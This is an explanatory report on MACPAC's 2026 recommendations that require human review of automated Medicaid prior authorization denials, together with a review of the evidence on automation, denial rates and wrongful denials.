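# MACPAC's 2026 recommendations on AI and automation in Medicaid prior authorization

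## What MACPAC recommended and how Medicaid prior authorization works

On May 7, 2026, the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), a nonpartisan body that advises the US Congress, voted 17-0 for each of four recommendations on automation in Medicaid prior authorization. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Under prior authorization, a payer must approve a service, item or drug before a provider supplies it. MACPAC uses "automation" to mean algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) that supplement or replace human action or decisions. It published the recommendations on June 15 in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), the second of seven chapters in its June report to Congress.

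In plain words, the four are:

- Recommendation 2.1: in managed care, where private plans run the benefits, federal guidance should make clear that a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorize every denial or reduction of care on grounds of medical necessity, even when software proposed it.
- Recommendation 2.2: federal rules should require the same kind of person to make those decisions in fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays providers directly.
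- Recommendation 2.3: federal guidance should show states how to use their existing oversight of plans to keep track of automation.
- Recommendation 2.4: states should change their contracts so that plans must disclose how they use automation.

MACPAC's first three recommendations ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to direct the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, to act. The fourth is addressed to the states. MACPAC did not ask Congress for legislation. Because MACPAC cannot make rules, a patient's request will be handled as before unless CMS, a state or a plan chooses to act. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that none of the four recommendations would affect direct federal spending on Medicaid.

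Staff changed the wording of 2.1 and 2.2 on the afternoon of the vote, after commissioner Patti Killingsworth pointed out that the drafts would also cover denials over benefit limits or administrative errors, which nobody needs medical expertise to review. They added "for determinations of medical necessity" to both before the roll call, as the transcript in MACPAC's *Public Session* (2026) shows. A smaller change came after the vote. Commissioners had approved a version of 2.3 that concerned automation in "utilization management", the whole set of controls that payers place on the use of care, but the published version concerns only prior authorization.

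MACPAC's commissioners sometimes disagree. In January 2026, two of the 17 voted against a recommendation on reporting home care workers' wages, according to the transcript of that month's *Public Session* (2026). The automation proposals probably passed more easily because they require little that is new. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said that people already review their denials.

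### Medicaid, its two payment systems and the Commission

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid, and each state runs its own program within federal rules. At the January meeting, Commissioner Doug Brown gave a rough, unofficial figure of 70 to 90 million Medicaid patients. These patients have lower incomes and more chronic disease than the general population. They also use more behavioral health care and more long-term services and supports, which help people with daily living at home or in an institution. Payers often require prior authorization for both kinds of care.

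Managed care is the predominant way of delivering Medicaid in most states, as MACPAC (2026) noted when it announced the June report. The state pays a health plan a fixed amount per enrollee, and the plan decides whether to approve requests for care under a contract that CMS reviews. In fee-for-service Medicaid, the state pays for each service, and the state agency or its contractor decides on requests. A managed care plan keeps some of what it does not spend on care, so, unlike a clinician, it has a financial reason to refuse requests. A state agency also has a budget to protect, but it does not earn a profit.

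Federal managed care regulations already require that "an individual who has appropriate expertise" make any decision to deny or reduce a requested service. Fee-for-service regulations do not, so MACPAC asks for guidance for managed care and an amended regulation for fee-for-service.

MACPAC belongs to the legislative branch. In announcing its June report, it described its audience as Congress, the health secretary and the states, and its subjects as Medicaid and the State Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). By law, it must report by March 15 and June 15 each year, every commissioner must vote on every recommendation, and the reports must include the votes. The 17 members include physicians, lawyers, a pharmacist and an actuary. A committee of commissioners checked for conflicts of interest on April 22 and found none relevant to the May votes.

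### One request, from order to appeal

Suppose a physician orders a powered wheelchair for a Medicaid patient with multiple sclerosis who can no longer manage a manual one. Wheelchairs are durable medical equipment, which commonly needs prior authorization, as do hospital stays, surgery, rehabilitation and non-emergency rides to appointments. Because the requirements vary by state and plan, the physician's office must first check whether this patient's plan requires approval for the chair. MACPAC's chapter lists this manual lookup, repeated for each payer, among the burdens of the process.

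The office then sends the plan clinical and administrative information. For a power wheelchair, this typically means the diagnosis, the results of a mobility exam, and the reasons a walker or manual wheelchair is not enough.

At the plan, a person or a program checks the request in two ways. The administrative check determines whether the form is complete, the plan covers the item and the supplier is in its network. A refusal on any of these points is an administrative denial. The clinical check determines whether the care is medically necessary. Federal Medicaid law does not define medical necessity, but MACPAC uses the term for care that is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that fits within a covered benefit. Plans use written criteria to decide this. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied how five plans handled requests under Medicaid's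 benefit for children and young people. It found that the plans compared requests with medical necessity criteria and carried out a second review before denying one. The plans differed on which services needed approval, with some requiring it for speech therapy or radiology and others not.

If everything is in order, the plan approves the chair and the supplier delivers it. If not, the plan can ask for more documents. It can also refuse the request or approve less than the physician ordered, such as a basic power chair without the tilting seat, and both of these decisions are called adverse determinations. The plan has seven calendar days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. According to *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025), a brief from the National Health Law Program, which advocates for Medicaid beneficiaries, the plan can take up to 14 more days if it has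 a good reason, such as missing documentation, but it must then tell the patient why and explain the right to appeal. If the plan issues a denial, it must also give the patient its reasons and, on request, the criteria it applied.

A patient first appeals to the plan that denied the request. If the plan upholds the denial, the patient can ask for a state fair hearing, where a state official hears the case. Fee-for-service patients go directly to the state hearing. In Medicare Advantage, the private-plan side of the federal program for older people, a denial the plan upholds goes automatically to an independent medical reviewer. Medicaid has no such automatic step, and many states offer no outside medical review.

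Few patients get far in the appeals process. KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, a health policy research organization's summary of federal findings on 2019 data, reports that about one-third of first appeals succeed, well below the rate in Medicare Advantage. Patients took only 2% of the denials that plans upheld to a state hearing. KFF suggests that people do not know about the hearing or find it too complicated. Because appeals are rare, when a plan wrongly refuses a wheelchair, the refusal usually stands, so getting the first decision right matters more than having a way to appeal it. Commissioner Dennis Heaphy made a similar point before the May vote, saying, "It's just so rare that people appeal."

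### The case for prior authorization, and the case against it

Payers defend prior authorization as a check on waste, which estimates put at $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year across US health care. Reviewing a request before the service is delivered can prevent unneeded care. It can also catch fraud before the program pays, since recovering the money later is harder. AHIP (2025), the trade association of health insurers, also argues that review keeps patients from low-value or unsafe care. It reports, from a survey of its members' Medicaid plans, that most claims need no prior authorization.

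The waste estimates show how large the problem is, but not how prior authorization affects it. For evidence of its effect, MACPAC's chapter relies on evaluations of two Medicare programs that required approval, one for scheduled non-emergency ambulance rides and one for hyperbaric oxygen, a treatment in a pressurized chamber. The chapter concludes from such studies that prior authorization can cut costs without harming the quality of care, though it gives no figure for the savings. These studies provide real evidence, but they cover narrow services. The need for repeated ambulance rides is fairly easy to judge from a form. It is much less clear whether the same result holds for decisions such as how many hours of home care a disabled person needs.

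Clinicians and patients' advocates object to the delay, the lost care and the paperwork. In a case study from an orthopedic surgery practice, drafting one request letter by hand took one to two hours. Surveys that MACPAC cites found that the process takes up a substantial part of staff time, and that some practices employ people who do nothing else. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) describes cancer patients who had to file a new request for each round of chemotherapy, and a young woman in Virginia whose plan refused a blood treatment for near-constant nerve pain. Her parents took tens of thousands of dollars out of their retirement savings to pay for it. These individual cases don't show how often such denials happen.

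The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that Medicaid plans denied one in eight prior authorization requests, and that some plans denied many more. A KFF analysis reported by MedCity News (2026) found that Medicaid managed care insurers denied a similar share in 2025, 14% of standard requests, compared with 12% in Medicare Advantage and 18% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. KFF looked at 14 insurers with about 71 million enrollees across the three markets. The two studies cover different sets of plans, so they don't prove that the Medicaid denial rate rose.

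The 14% denial rate doesn't show whether prior authorization is mostly blocking unnecessary care, as intended, or harming patients by blocking care they need, so both camps can cite it. Finding out requires a second review of a sample of denied requests. The inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage in 2022 and found that plans had denied some requests incorrectly, which may have delayed or prevented necessary care. In KFF's consumer survey, Medicaid patients were more likely than others to report problems with prior authorization. This suggests they may fare worse, but the survey doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong.

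### The 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal on drugs

The deadlines in the wheelchair example come from a rule that CMS published on February 8, 2024. It is usually called the interoperability rule because much of it concerns how computer systems exchange data. The rule applies to Medicaid and CHIP, in both managed care and fee-for-service, and to Medicare Advantage and insurers on the federal marketplace.

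Its most visible change is to decision deadlines. Medicaid managed care plans now have seven days to decide a standard request, down from 14, and still have 72 hours for an urgent one. Fee-for-service programs had no federal deadline before January 1, 2026, when the same two limits took effect for them. In a bulletin to state agencies, *Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule Deadline*, CMS invited states that could not meet these requirements to write before April 1, 2025 with their reasons and their own target date. For many managed care plans, the seven-day limit made no difference. Raphael (2025), in *Prior Authorization Process Policies in Medicaid Managed Care*, presented a survey of state policies as of July 2024, and Fierce Healthcare reported from it that more than half of the 36 responding states already required standard decisions within seven days or less.

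Payers must also give the provider a specific reason for each denial. With that reason, the physician in the wheelchair case knows whether to send a missing form or dispute the payer's assessment of the patient's arms.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that each year a payer must also publish a list of the items and services that need approval, the percentages of standard and expedited requests that it approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests that it approved only after an appeal, and how long its decisions took. The 14% figure for 2025 is available because of this requirement. But a payer reports one total for all its medical items and services in each line of business, so a plan could approve nearly every scan, deny half of its wheelchair requests, and still report an ordinary average. The totals also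 don't separate the requests that software handled from the rest.

The last part, due in 2027, is a set of application programming interfaces, which are standard connections that let one computer system query another. They should let a physician's software check whether the chair needs approval and track the request without a phone call or fax. MACPAC does not count these interfaces as automation because they only transmit information. They may well still speed up automation, because a program can judge a request sent as structured data far more easily than a scanned fax.

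The rule excludes prescription drugs, which have their own process. Medicaid programs and plans keep lists of preferred drugs, and MACPAC's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2024) notes that they may require approval for anything off the list. Brown, who started his career in a prior authorization call center, told his fellow commissioners that if the state preferred three drugs and the physician had ordered another, he would ask whether there was a therapeutic reason not to try a preferred one first. If there was, he overrode the block, and if not, the physician switched and he closed the case. On April 14, 2026, CMS proposed a second rule that would extend many of the 2024 requirements to drugs.

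Neither the final rule nor MACPAC's account of the proposal addresses who or what may make prior authorization decisions. A plan could meet every deadline and publish every required figure while using software for most of the work.

### How MACPAC did the study

The project grew out of MACPAC's earlier work on denials and appeals in managed care, which produced a chapter in its March 2024 report. For the new study, the Commission hired Mathematica, a research firm that had also evaluated the two Medicare programs mentioned above. Mathematica reviewed federal and state policy and the literature on automation in prior authorization. It also interviewed state Medicaid staff, federal officials, managed care plans, technology vendors, and representatives of providers and beneficiaries.

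On February 28, 2025, Liebman and Rogers (2025) presented *Automation in the Prior Authorization Process* to commissioners, covering the background and a research plan that included profiles of seven states and interviews with officials in each. A panel of outside speakers followed that spring. Staff presented their findings on January 30, 2026. In *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, Jones and Rogers (2026) summarized the technology's use in Medicaid as "nascent and poorly documented".

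Some of the ideas raised that day shaped the later work. Commissioner Angelo Giardino, a former medical director of a Medicaid plan, wanted guiding principles, and by March the slides included three: automation can make the process more efficient, disclosure is needed to see its risks, and policy should be reviewed regularly as the technology changes. John McCarthy asked whether Medicaid could align its requirements with Medicare's, and the final chapter lists closer alignment as one benefit of the first two recommendations. Brown suggested that third parties audit denials and that CMS certify AI systems before states use them, but neither idea was among the four policy options that Jones and Rogers presented on March 5. Those options became draft recommendations on April 9 and, with the changes already described, the text of May 7.

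MACPAC mainly studied what people say about automation. Nobody on the project audited a tool, examined its code or re-judged a sample of its decisions. The chapter's statement that plans' software approves requests or passes them to a clinician but never denies them comes from interviews, and plans have an obvious interest in saying so. States and vendors agreed, which lends the claim some support, but they also had reasons to give that answer, and the states told MACPAC that they could see little of what their plans were doing.

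Readers also cannot easily judge how well the interviews represent the field, because the chapter identifies its sources only by type, as "one state" or "one managed care plan". A remark could come from a national insurer with millions of Medicaid members or from a small local plan. Anonymity may have made interviewees more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the sample.

MACPAC deliberately limited its study to the authorization decision and the steps around it, leaving out the use of automation in appeals and in writing the clinical criteria. The second omission is a large one. A plan could use software to draft stricter criteria for power wheelchairs and then have a physician apply them by hand to every request, and the study would not have covered that use of software.

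## What counts as automation and where it is used

MACPAC's chapter defines automation broadly, including both software that assists people and software that replaces them. The definition covers a program that only summarizes a patient's chart for a nurse as well as one that approves a scan without human review. It excludes tools that only carry data or check its transmission, such as the interfaces due in 2027, but the distinction can be slight. Software that turns a faxed request into searchable text counts, since MACPAC lists it among the states' uses of generative AI.

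### One MRI request through three kinds of tool

Suppose a physician requests an MRI for a patient with lower back pain. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) report on a workshop with insurers, health systems, developers and federal agencies, gives this as an example of a straightforward request. Suppose also that the plan's criteria call for six weeks of physical therapy first, unless the patient has a warning sign such as new weakness in a leg.

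A rules-based algorithm is a fixed series of if-then steps. To request a scan, the physician's office enters the diagnosis, the procedure, the number of weeks of therapy, and a yes or no for each warning sign. The program compares these entries with the criteria and either approves the scan or sends the request to a person. Anyone with access to the rules can find the step at which a request failed and compare it with the written policy. The weak point is the input, because a request fails if the physician recorded the therapy only in a free-text note, leaving the program's therapy field blank.

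Predictive AI finds patterns in past data and uses them to forecast an outcome. A vendor might train a model on several years of a plan's MRI requests and decisions. The model then uses a new patient's age, diagnoses and earlier claims to estimate the chance that a reviewer would approve the scan, say 93%. The plan picks a cutoff, perhaps 90%, and approves everything above it. An auditor can later retrieve the inputs, the score and the cutoff, and can measure how often the model was right over thousands of requests. Explaining one patient's score is much harder. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, note that predictive models offer little information about what drives a particular denial, which makes the denial hard to challenge. The score also forecasts what the plan would have done, so if the plan used to refuse MRIs wrongly,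 the model will have learned to predict those refusals.

Generative AI writes new text, such as a letter, a summary or a draft explanation, from the chart notes, the plan's policy and an instruction. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, researchers told a model to write as a board-certified kidney specialist, in at most 350 words, with a diagnosis code, the clinical reasoning and at least one linked reference. Unlike a bare score, such a letter can be checked sentence by sentence against the chart. But it doesn't record how the model produced it, and a second run may produce a different letter. Diane, Gencarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing ChatGPT to Streamline the Generation of Prior Authorization Letters*, warn that ChatGPT can also invent plausible-looking references.

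Payers can combine these tools. For example, a language model could find the number of weeks of therapy in the physician's note and pass it to the fixed rules. If that number was wrong, the rules' log would still show no error, so an auditor would have to check the note as well.

### Tools at each step of a request

Before sending the MRI request, the physician's office needs to know whether the plan requires approval. According to PHTI, four major US insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and only 3% of those codes are on all four lists. Software linked to each payer's rules can check whether approval is needed, and chatbots can search long coverage manuals. One state told MACPAC it had given its caseworkers a chatbot for its long-term care manual. Other tools pull the diagnosis and test results from the patient's electronic record, fill in the form and draft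 the letter.

Developers are also trying to let plans make decisions during the patient's visit. PHTI describes a physician who orders 18 sessions of physical therapy when the guideline supports 12. The software flags the difference, shows that the plan could approve 12 immediately, and lists what the plan would need to consider more. If the physician settles for 12, the plan has no denial to record. PHTI considers the existing versions too narrow to scale up yet.

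At the plan, software first turns faxes and free-text notes into usable data. It then sends each request to a suitable reviewer, such as a pharmacist for a drug, and flags requests that look mistaken or fraudulent. The plan uses fixed rules to identify requests it can approve immediately. After the decision, generative AI can draft the approval notice or the reasons for a denial. The provider's staff may use a tool that predicts which denials the plan is likely to reverse on appeal and drafts the appeal letter. Some states use generative AI to summarize their reviewers' notes when responding to appeals.

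### Tools that approve or refer

States and plans that let software make decisions described similar processes to MACPAC. The software approves a request if it meets all the criteria and otherwise refers it to a clinician, who can approve it, ask for more information or deny it. In AHIP's 2025 survey, 100% of Medicaid plans said that AI or algorithms never deny a request on clinical grounds without a clinician's review.

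Having software approve requests or refer them to a clinician suits prior authorization because plans approve most requests anyway. Software can clear the easy ones and leave reviewers more time for the rest. This also limits the damage from mistakes. If the software wrongly approves an MRI, the plan pays for an unnecessary scan. If it refers a request it should have approved, the patient waits, but loses the scan only if the clinician also makes a mistake. Automatic approval will probably spread. In June 2025, more than 50 health plans pledged to respond in real time to at least 80% of electronic requests with complete documentation by 2027, which would hardly be possible if people had to read each one.

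One state told MACPAC that its system issues denials automatically, but only for administrative reasons. It rejects a request if the service doesn't need prior authorization or if the form is incomplete, tells the provider why, and directs the provider to resubmit. If the service needs no approval, the rejection should have little effect on the patient, since the provider can go ahead. But a rejection over a missing document can delay care, and MACPAC's recommendations would not require a person to make that decision, because they cover only medical necessity.

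### How many states, plans and providers use it

All the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed reported using automation, most often rules-based algorithms. Some programs have used these if-then rules for a long time. The states and plans used automation more for imaging, medical equipment, dental care and drugs than for other services, and only some used it to make decisions. MACPAC describes AI in prior authorization as being at an early stage, and states and vendors said it was less common in fee-for-service Medicaid than in managed care.

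In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Mello and colleagues report that 84% used AI for some purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization. The survey covered insurers in 16 states and was not limited to Medicaid. Because it is two years old, the share of Medicaid plans using AI for prior authorization could now be well above 37%.

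Most states can't supply a better number because they don't require plans to disclose the use of AI in prior authorization. KFF's *A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead* reports that fewer than a quarter of the responding states with managed care had such a requirement as of July 1, 2025.

Requests sent by fax, phone and mail still hold automation back. AHIP found that they account for nearly half of all prior authorization requests at an average Medicaid plan. PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation, which staff use to prepare requests. Small practices may be far behind, since MACPAC's interviewees said that smaller organizations, often rural ones, lack the money and staff for automation.

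### Where the efficiency claims come from

MACPAC cites a median approval time of 29 seconds as an example of what automation can do. The number comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Optum Rx automates prior authorization process for prescription drugs* (2024), an article about a tool that the company's pharmacy benefits business built with Surescripts, a health information network. They piloted it in 2024 at the Cleveland Clinic and one other large health system. The tool uses data from the patient's record to answer the plan's clinical questions, and approves the drug if the patient meets every criterion.

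The company compares the 29 seconds with two baselines. The first is 8.5 hours, which would make the tool about 1,000 times faster but presumably includes waiting for an answer. The second is the 15 to 20 minutes that health care organizations reported for a manual request for GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes medicine, which would make the tool 30 to 40 times faster. The tool automatically approved only 25% of the applicable requests, and providers have to enter the information by hand when it can't approve one. The 29 seconds therefore appears to describe the easiest requests for selected drugs, and can't be used to estimate how long a plan would need for a power wheelchair request.

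UnitedHealth Group also reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for lack of information in the pilot, results that may matter more to patients. Optum planned to extend the tool to more than 45 drugs and 20 health systems by January 2026.

MACPAC also cites a case in which ChatGPT cut the time to draft one letter to ten minutes, from the usual one to two hours. Diane and colleagues needed an insurer's approval for a cartilage implant in the knee of a 51-year-old woman. Their prompt described the procedure and its goals but included nothing from her record. The senior surgeon edited the draft, and the insurer approved the operation. The surgeons didn't time the same task done by hand, and they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had made approval more likely. Much stronger models are now available, so an office might save more time today, but finding out would take many letters and a comparison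 group.

MACPAC's third piece of evidence is *Managing prior approval for site-of-service referrals* (Dada, Mundly and colleagues, 2022), which it presents as support for the idea that automated decisions can lead to more appropriate and cost-effective care. The researchers worked with Priority Partners, a Medicaid plan in Maryland with about 300,000 members. They searched the plan's past claims for hospital procedures that cheaper surgical centers could have done, but their algorithm didn't decide any requests.

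The team began with 64,884 episodes of outpatient hospital care that each cost at least $500. They used fixed rules to remove episodes linked to emergency visits, patients aged 18 or younger, and cases complicated enough to justify a hospital, which left 41,649. They then looked for surgical centers that had billed the plan for the same procedure, and dropped any case with potential savings under $100. This left 7,679 cases that could have moved to a surgical center, with potential savings of $8.2 million, or about $1,068 per case.

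The savings are a projection, since no patient actually changed where they received care. Dada and colleagues assumed, citing earlier research, that the quality of care would be the same in both places. They did not account for patients' travel or subtract the cost of running the policy. They were cautious in other respects, such as counting only the most expensive item in each episode. They produced a list of procedures and hospitals for which the plan could start to require prior authorization.

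### How accurately the tools apply coverage criteria

A fast approval is useful only if the tool applies the criteria correctly. Mello and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that concrete evidence of how effective AI tools are in insurance "remains scarce". MACPAC, relying on related work by the same team, says that no study has compared rates of denials, or of wrongful denials, with and without automation.

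Brazil offers a rough comparison. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* compared an AI model with the human gatekeepers who screen specialist referrals in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. The model's performance was moderate, but slightly better than the gatekeepers'. It wrongly authorized fewer referrals but held back more that should have been authorized. The researchers estimated that it could immediately authorize 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals. They found its errors tolerable because a referral that the model held back led to a request for more information, not a refusal. The same reasoning supports the approve-or-refer design in Medicaid. The model's accuracy may not carry over, however, because screening referrals is a different task from applying an American plan's criteria for an MRI.

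Researchers could test a language model on coverage criteria by giving it the policy and the charts from past requests and comparing its answers with the correct ones, but it is hard to know which answers are correct. PHTI notes that medical necessity criteria differ between plans, and that reviewers at the same plan can reach different decisions. If two physicians disagree about a patient, a model that agrees with one of them is wrong by the other's standard. The chart may also lack the fact that matters, such as whether the patient has anyone at home to help. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes reading the chart, but it would not solve either problem.

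### Whether simple rules should count

People in all the groups MACPAC interviewed wanted policymakers to distinguish rules-based algorithms from machine learning. They warned that inconsistent definitions could put heavy requirements on basic tools, such as a clinical flow chart, or too few on riskier AI. Advocates for providers and beneficiaries still wanted a broad definition that includes simple rules, because these can cause harm too. One advocate had found a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm that led to large numbers of people being denied care. Some state laws cover only AI, while others also cover rules-based algorithms.

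The advocates have the better argument on who may deny care. Wrongly losing hours of home care does the same harm whether the cause was a simple formula or a more complex system, and a clinician has to read the same file whichever program flagged it. A narrow definition of AI would also give vendors a reason to argue that their products fall outside it.

The case for treating the tools differently is stronger for testing. A plan can check fixed rules against its written policy once, and again whenever someone edits them. A predictive model needs regular testing on new cases, because its accuracy can fall as patients and treatments change, even if the code doesn't. MACPAC's broad definition allows this difference, since under Recommendation 2.4 each state could ask plans for more detail about a predictive model than about a flow chart.

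### Providers and payers automating against each other

Providers and payers are buying automation tools at the same time. A provider with software that drafts requests and appeals can send more of them. The payer then needs software to keep up, and if that software finds more gaps in the paperwork, the provider has a reason to automate its replies. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) calls this an "automation arms race" and argues that both sides can profit from it while total costs rise.

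PHTI estimates that each submission cycle costs the plan $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If software halved the cost of a cycle but the number of cycles tripled, total spending would rise by half. Several people at PHTI's workshop said they had already seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request. One provider complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions". These remarks were anonymous, and nobody gave a count. But PHTI also found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the AI's own cost is included.

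Automation can also help insurers and providers share information. The UnitedHealth pilot connected the patient's record directly to the plan's criteria, and appeals fell. Mello and colleagues found that some vendors sell shared tools to insurers and providers, which aim to give both the same data and decision framework. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* likewise treats AI as a possible way to reduce the cost of coordination. These approaches work best when the dispute is over missing documents. If the two sides disagree about whether the patient needs the care, a better connection will only reveal the disagreement sooner.

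Competition between Medicaid providers and plans to automate prior authorization would also be uneven. A rural clinic that can't afford the software would still write its letters by hand, while the plan could question them at almost no cost.

### Whether cheaper review leads to more of it

Mello and colleagues raise a related fear, that by making reviews cheaper AI could "supercharge a flawed process". The economic logic is simple. Let *c* be what it costs a plan to review one request, *p* the share of requests that review stops, and *s* the amount the plan saves on each request it stops. Review pays for itself when

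*p* × *s* > *c*.

If review costs $45 and stops one request in ten, the plan gains only on services that cost more than $450. If software lowers the cost to $5, the threshold falls to $50, and many cheap, routine services become worth reviewing. The plan's calculation leaves out the provider's $20 to $30 and the patient's wait.

Dada and colleagues applied this reasoning in the Maryland study, leaving out cases with less than $100 in potential savings because the savings had to exceed the policy's administrative cost. If review cost less, the plan could lower that floor and require approval for more procedures. Prior authorization is already expanding in Medicare. Traditional, government-run Medicare has historically not used it to control the use of care, but CMS is now testing it there with AI, through a program called WISeR, for a limited set of services at high risk of waste.

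Private plans, by contrast, report that they are requiring prior authorization less often. *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization* (Myshko, 2026) describes cuts by insurers that had joined an industry commitment to reduce its use. UnitedHealth Group dropped the requirement for home health services in 2025, which it says removed nearly 10% of its insurance arm's prior authorization volume, and in May 2026 it committed to eliminating another 30% by the end of the year. The American Medical Association replies that physicians still complete 39 requests a week.

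Both sides could be right. An insurer can drop many rarely used codes from its list without much reducing the number of requests, so UnitedHealth's pledge on volume is more meaningful. The cuts do count against the prediction that cheaper review leads to more of it, at least for now. But insurers made them after a public promise, and they might add requirements again when public attention fades. Federal rules now require payers to publish a list each year of the services that need approval, so researchers will be able to compare the lists and see whether they do.

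## Evidence on wrong denials and biased tools

Critics of automated review often claim that insurers deny more care than they used to, that more of those denials are wrong, and that automation is the reason. Counting denials over several years can show whether they have risen. To find out whether wrong denials have risen, researchers have to review a sample of files from each period again. To test whether automation is the cause, they have to compare requests that went through the software with similar requests that didn't.

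One claim can be true without the others. If new software detects that a patient requesting a power wheelchair already has a working one, the plan denies more requests but makes no more mistakes. If a plan tightens its criteria in the same month it buys software, wrong denials may rise for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Wrong denials before the current tools

The most careful federal check of denied requests is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians reviewed the medical records in some of them. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage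 rules.

The reviewers found two common causes. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. Others had said that a file lacked documents when it already held enough to show that the patient needed the care. Either mistake can happen without software, since a nurse applying the X-ray rule would refuse the same MRI as a program would.

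The inspector general also sampled 250 denied claims for care that providers had already delivered, and found that 18% of the claims met the rules. Most of these errors happened because reviewers overlooked a document or because the insurer had programmed or updated its system incorrectly. So wrong denials were common enough to worry about before the recent spread of AI.

In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed about 86,000 of those denials after an appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, there would be 195,000 wrong denials, more than twice the number reversed on appeal. This estimate is rough because the 13% comes from one week at 15 insurers in 2019.

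Medicaid has no comparable estimate. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports 2019 figures from 115 managed care plans in 37 states. Seven companies ran the plans, which covered 29.8 million people. They denied 2.2 million prior authorization requests, or 12.5%. Denial rates ranged from 2% to 41%, and 12 plans denied more than a quarter of requests. Molina Healthcare ran seven of those 12. State policy can't fully explain the spread, because California, Georgia and Michigan each had one plan below 10% and another above 25%.

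The inspector general did not reassess any of these Medicaid denials. Only 13 of the 37 states said they regularly checked a sample of denials, and several of those had found plans wrongly refusing drug treatment, children's health screening or hospital care.

### What appeals can and can't show

Patients and providers appealed 11% of the Medicaid denials in 2019, and the plans fully or partly reversed 36% of the appealed denials. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of theirs that year. Medicaid plans might have made fewer mistakes, but the HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers have a reason to look harder at first appeals, because an independent reviewer automatically sees any denial they uphold. In the 14 states that let Medicaid patients request an outside medical review, reviewers overturned 46% of the denials that reached them, all of which the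 plans had already upheld on appeal.

Appeals put only loose limits on the number of wrong denials. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and that every unsuccessful one concerned a correct denial. Nothing is known about the denials that nobody appealed, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from

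*a* × *r* to 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

By this measure, between 4% and 93% of Medicaid denials in 2019 were wrong. The true share is surely far below 93%, but the appeals data can't rule out a figure that high. Even 4% could be too high, because a plan may reverse a denial that was reasonable until the physician sent a missing test result.

### Whether denials are rising

Payers had to publish prior authorization figures for the first time in 2026. In KFF's analysis of 14 insurers, Medicaid plans denied 14% of standard requests in 2025 and Medicare Advantage plans denied 12%. The inspector general's figures for 2019 were 12.5% for Medicaid and 5.7% for Medicare Advantage, which suggests that denial rates rose slightly in Medicaid and doubled in Medicare Advantage.

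The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two Medicaid figures cover different companies and the 2025 figures leave out urgent requests. Stanford Law School notes that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. A jump in denials from under 7% to 12% in two years would be very abrupt, so at least part of it probably comes from differences in what each source counts. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the total at nearly 53 million decisions in 2024, so one percentage point is about half a million requests.

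A plan's denial rate can also rise when the plan isn't denying more care. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, cites an industry report that insurers had cut prior authorizations by 6.5 million. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests and denies 100 of them. If it then drops the requirement for a service it always approved, and 200 requests disappear, its denial rate rises from 10% to 12.5% even though it still denies 100 requests. Software in physicians' offices can lower the rate if it leads physicians to trim orders to fit the plan's guideline, because care that is never requested isn't counted as denied.

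### UnitedHealth and care after a hospital stay

Suspicion of automation is strongest in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving a hospital. Ziegler (2026) opens a law review article with Carol Clemens, who entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. Ten days later, her insurer refused to cover her care there. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a tool contributed to such a refusal. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

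In 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used figures obtained from inside the industry to report that UnitedHealthcare, a Medicare Advantage insurer, had denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. MACPAC writes in its chapter that the increase "coincided" with the introduction of automation.

This is good evidence that denials rose at one large insurer for one kind of care, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong or what caused the rise. The company could have tightened its criteria, given more of the work to a contractor or pressed its reviewers to be stricter, with or without new software. 2020 is also a poor baseline because it was the first year of the pandemic, when hospital use and insurers' approval rules were unusual. The case against the software would be much stronger if other insurers that had not automated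 saw no such rise over the same two years.

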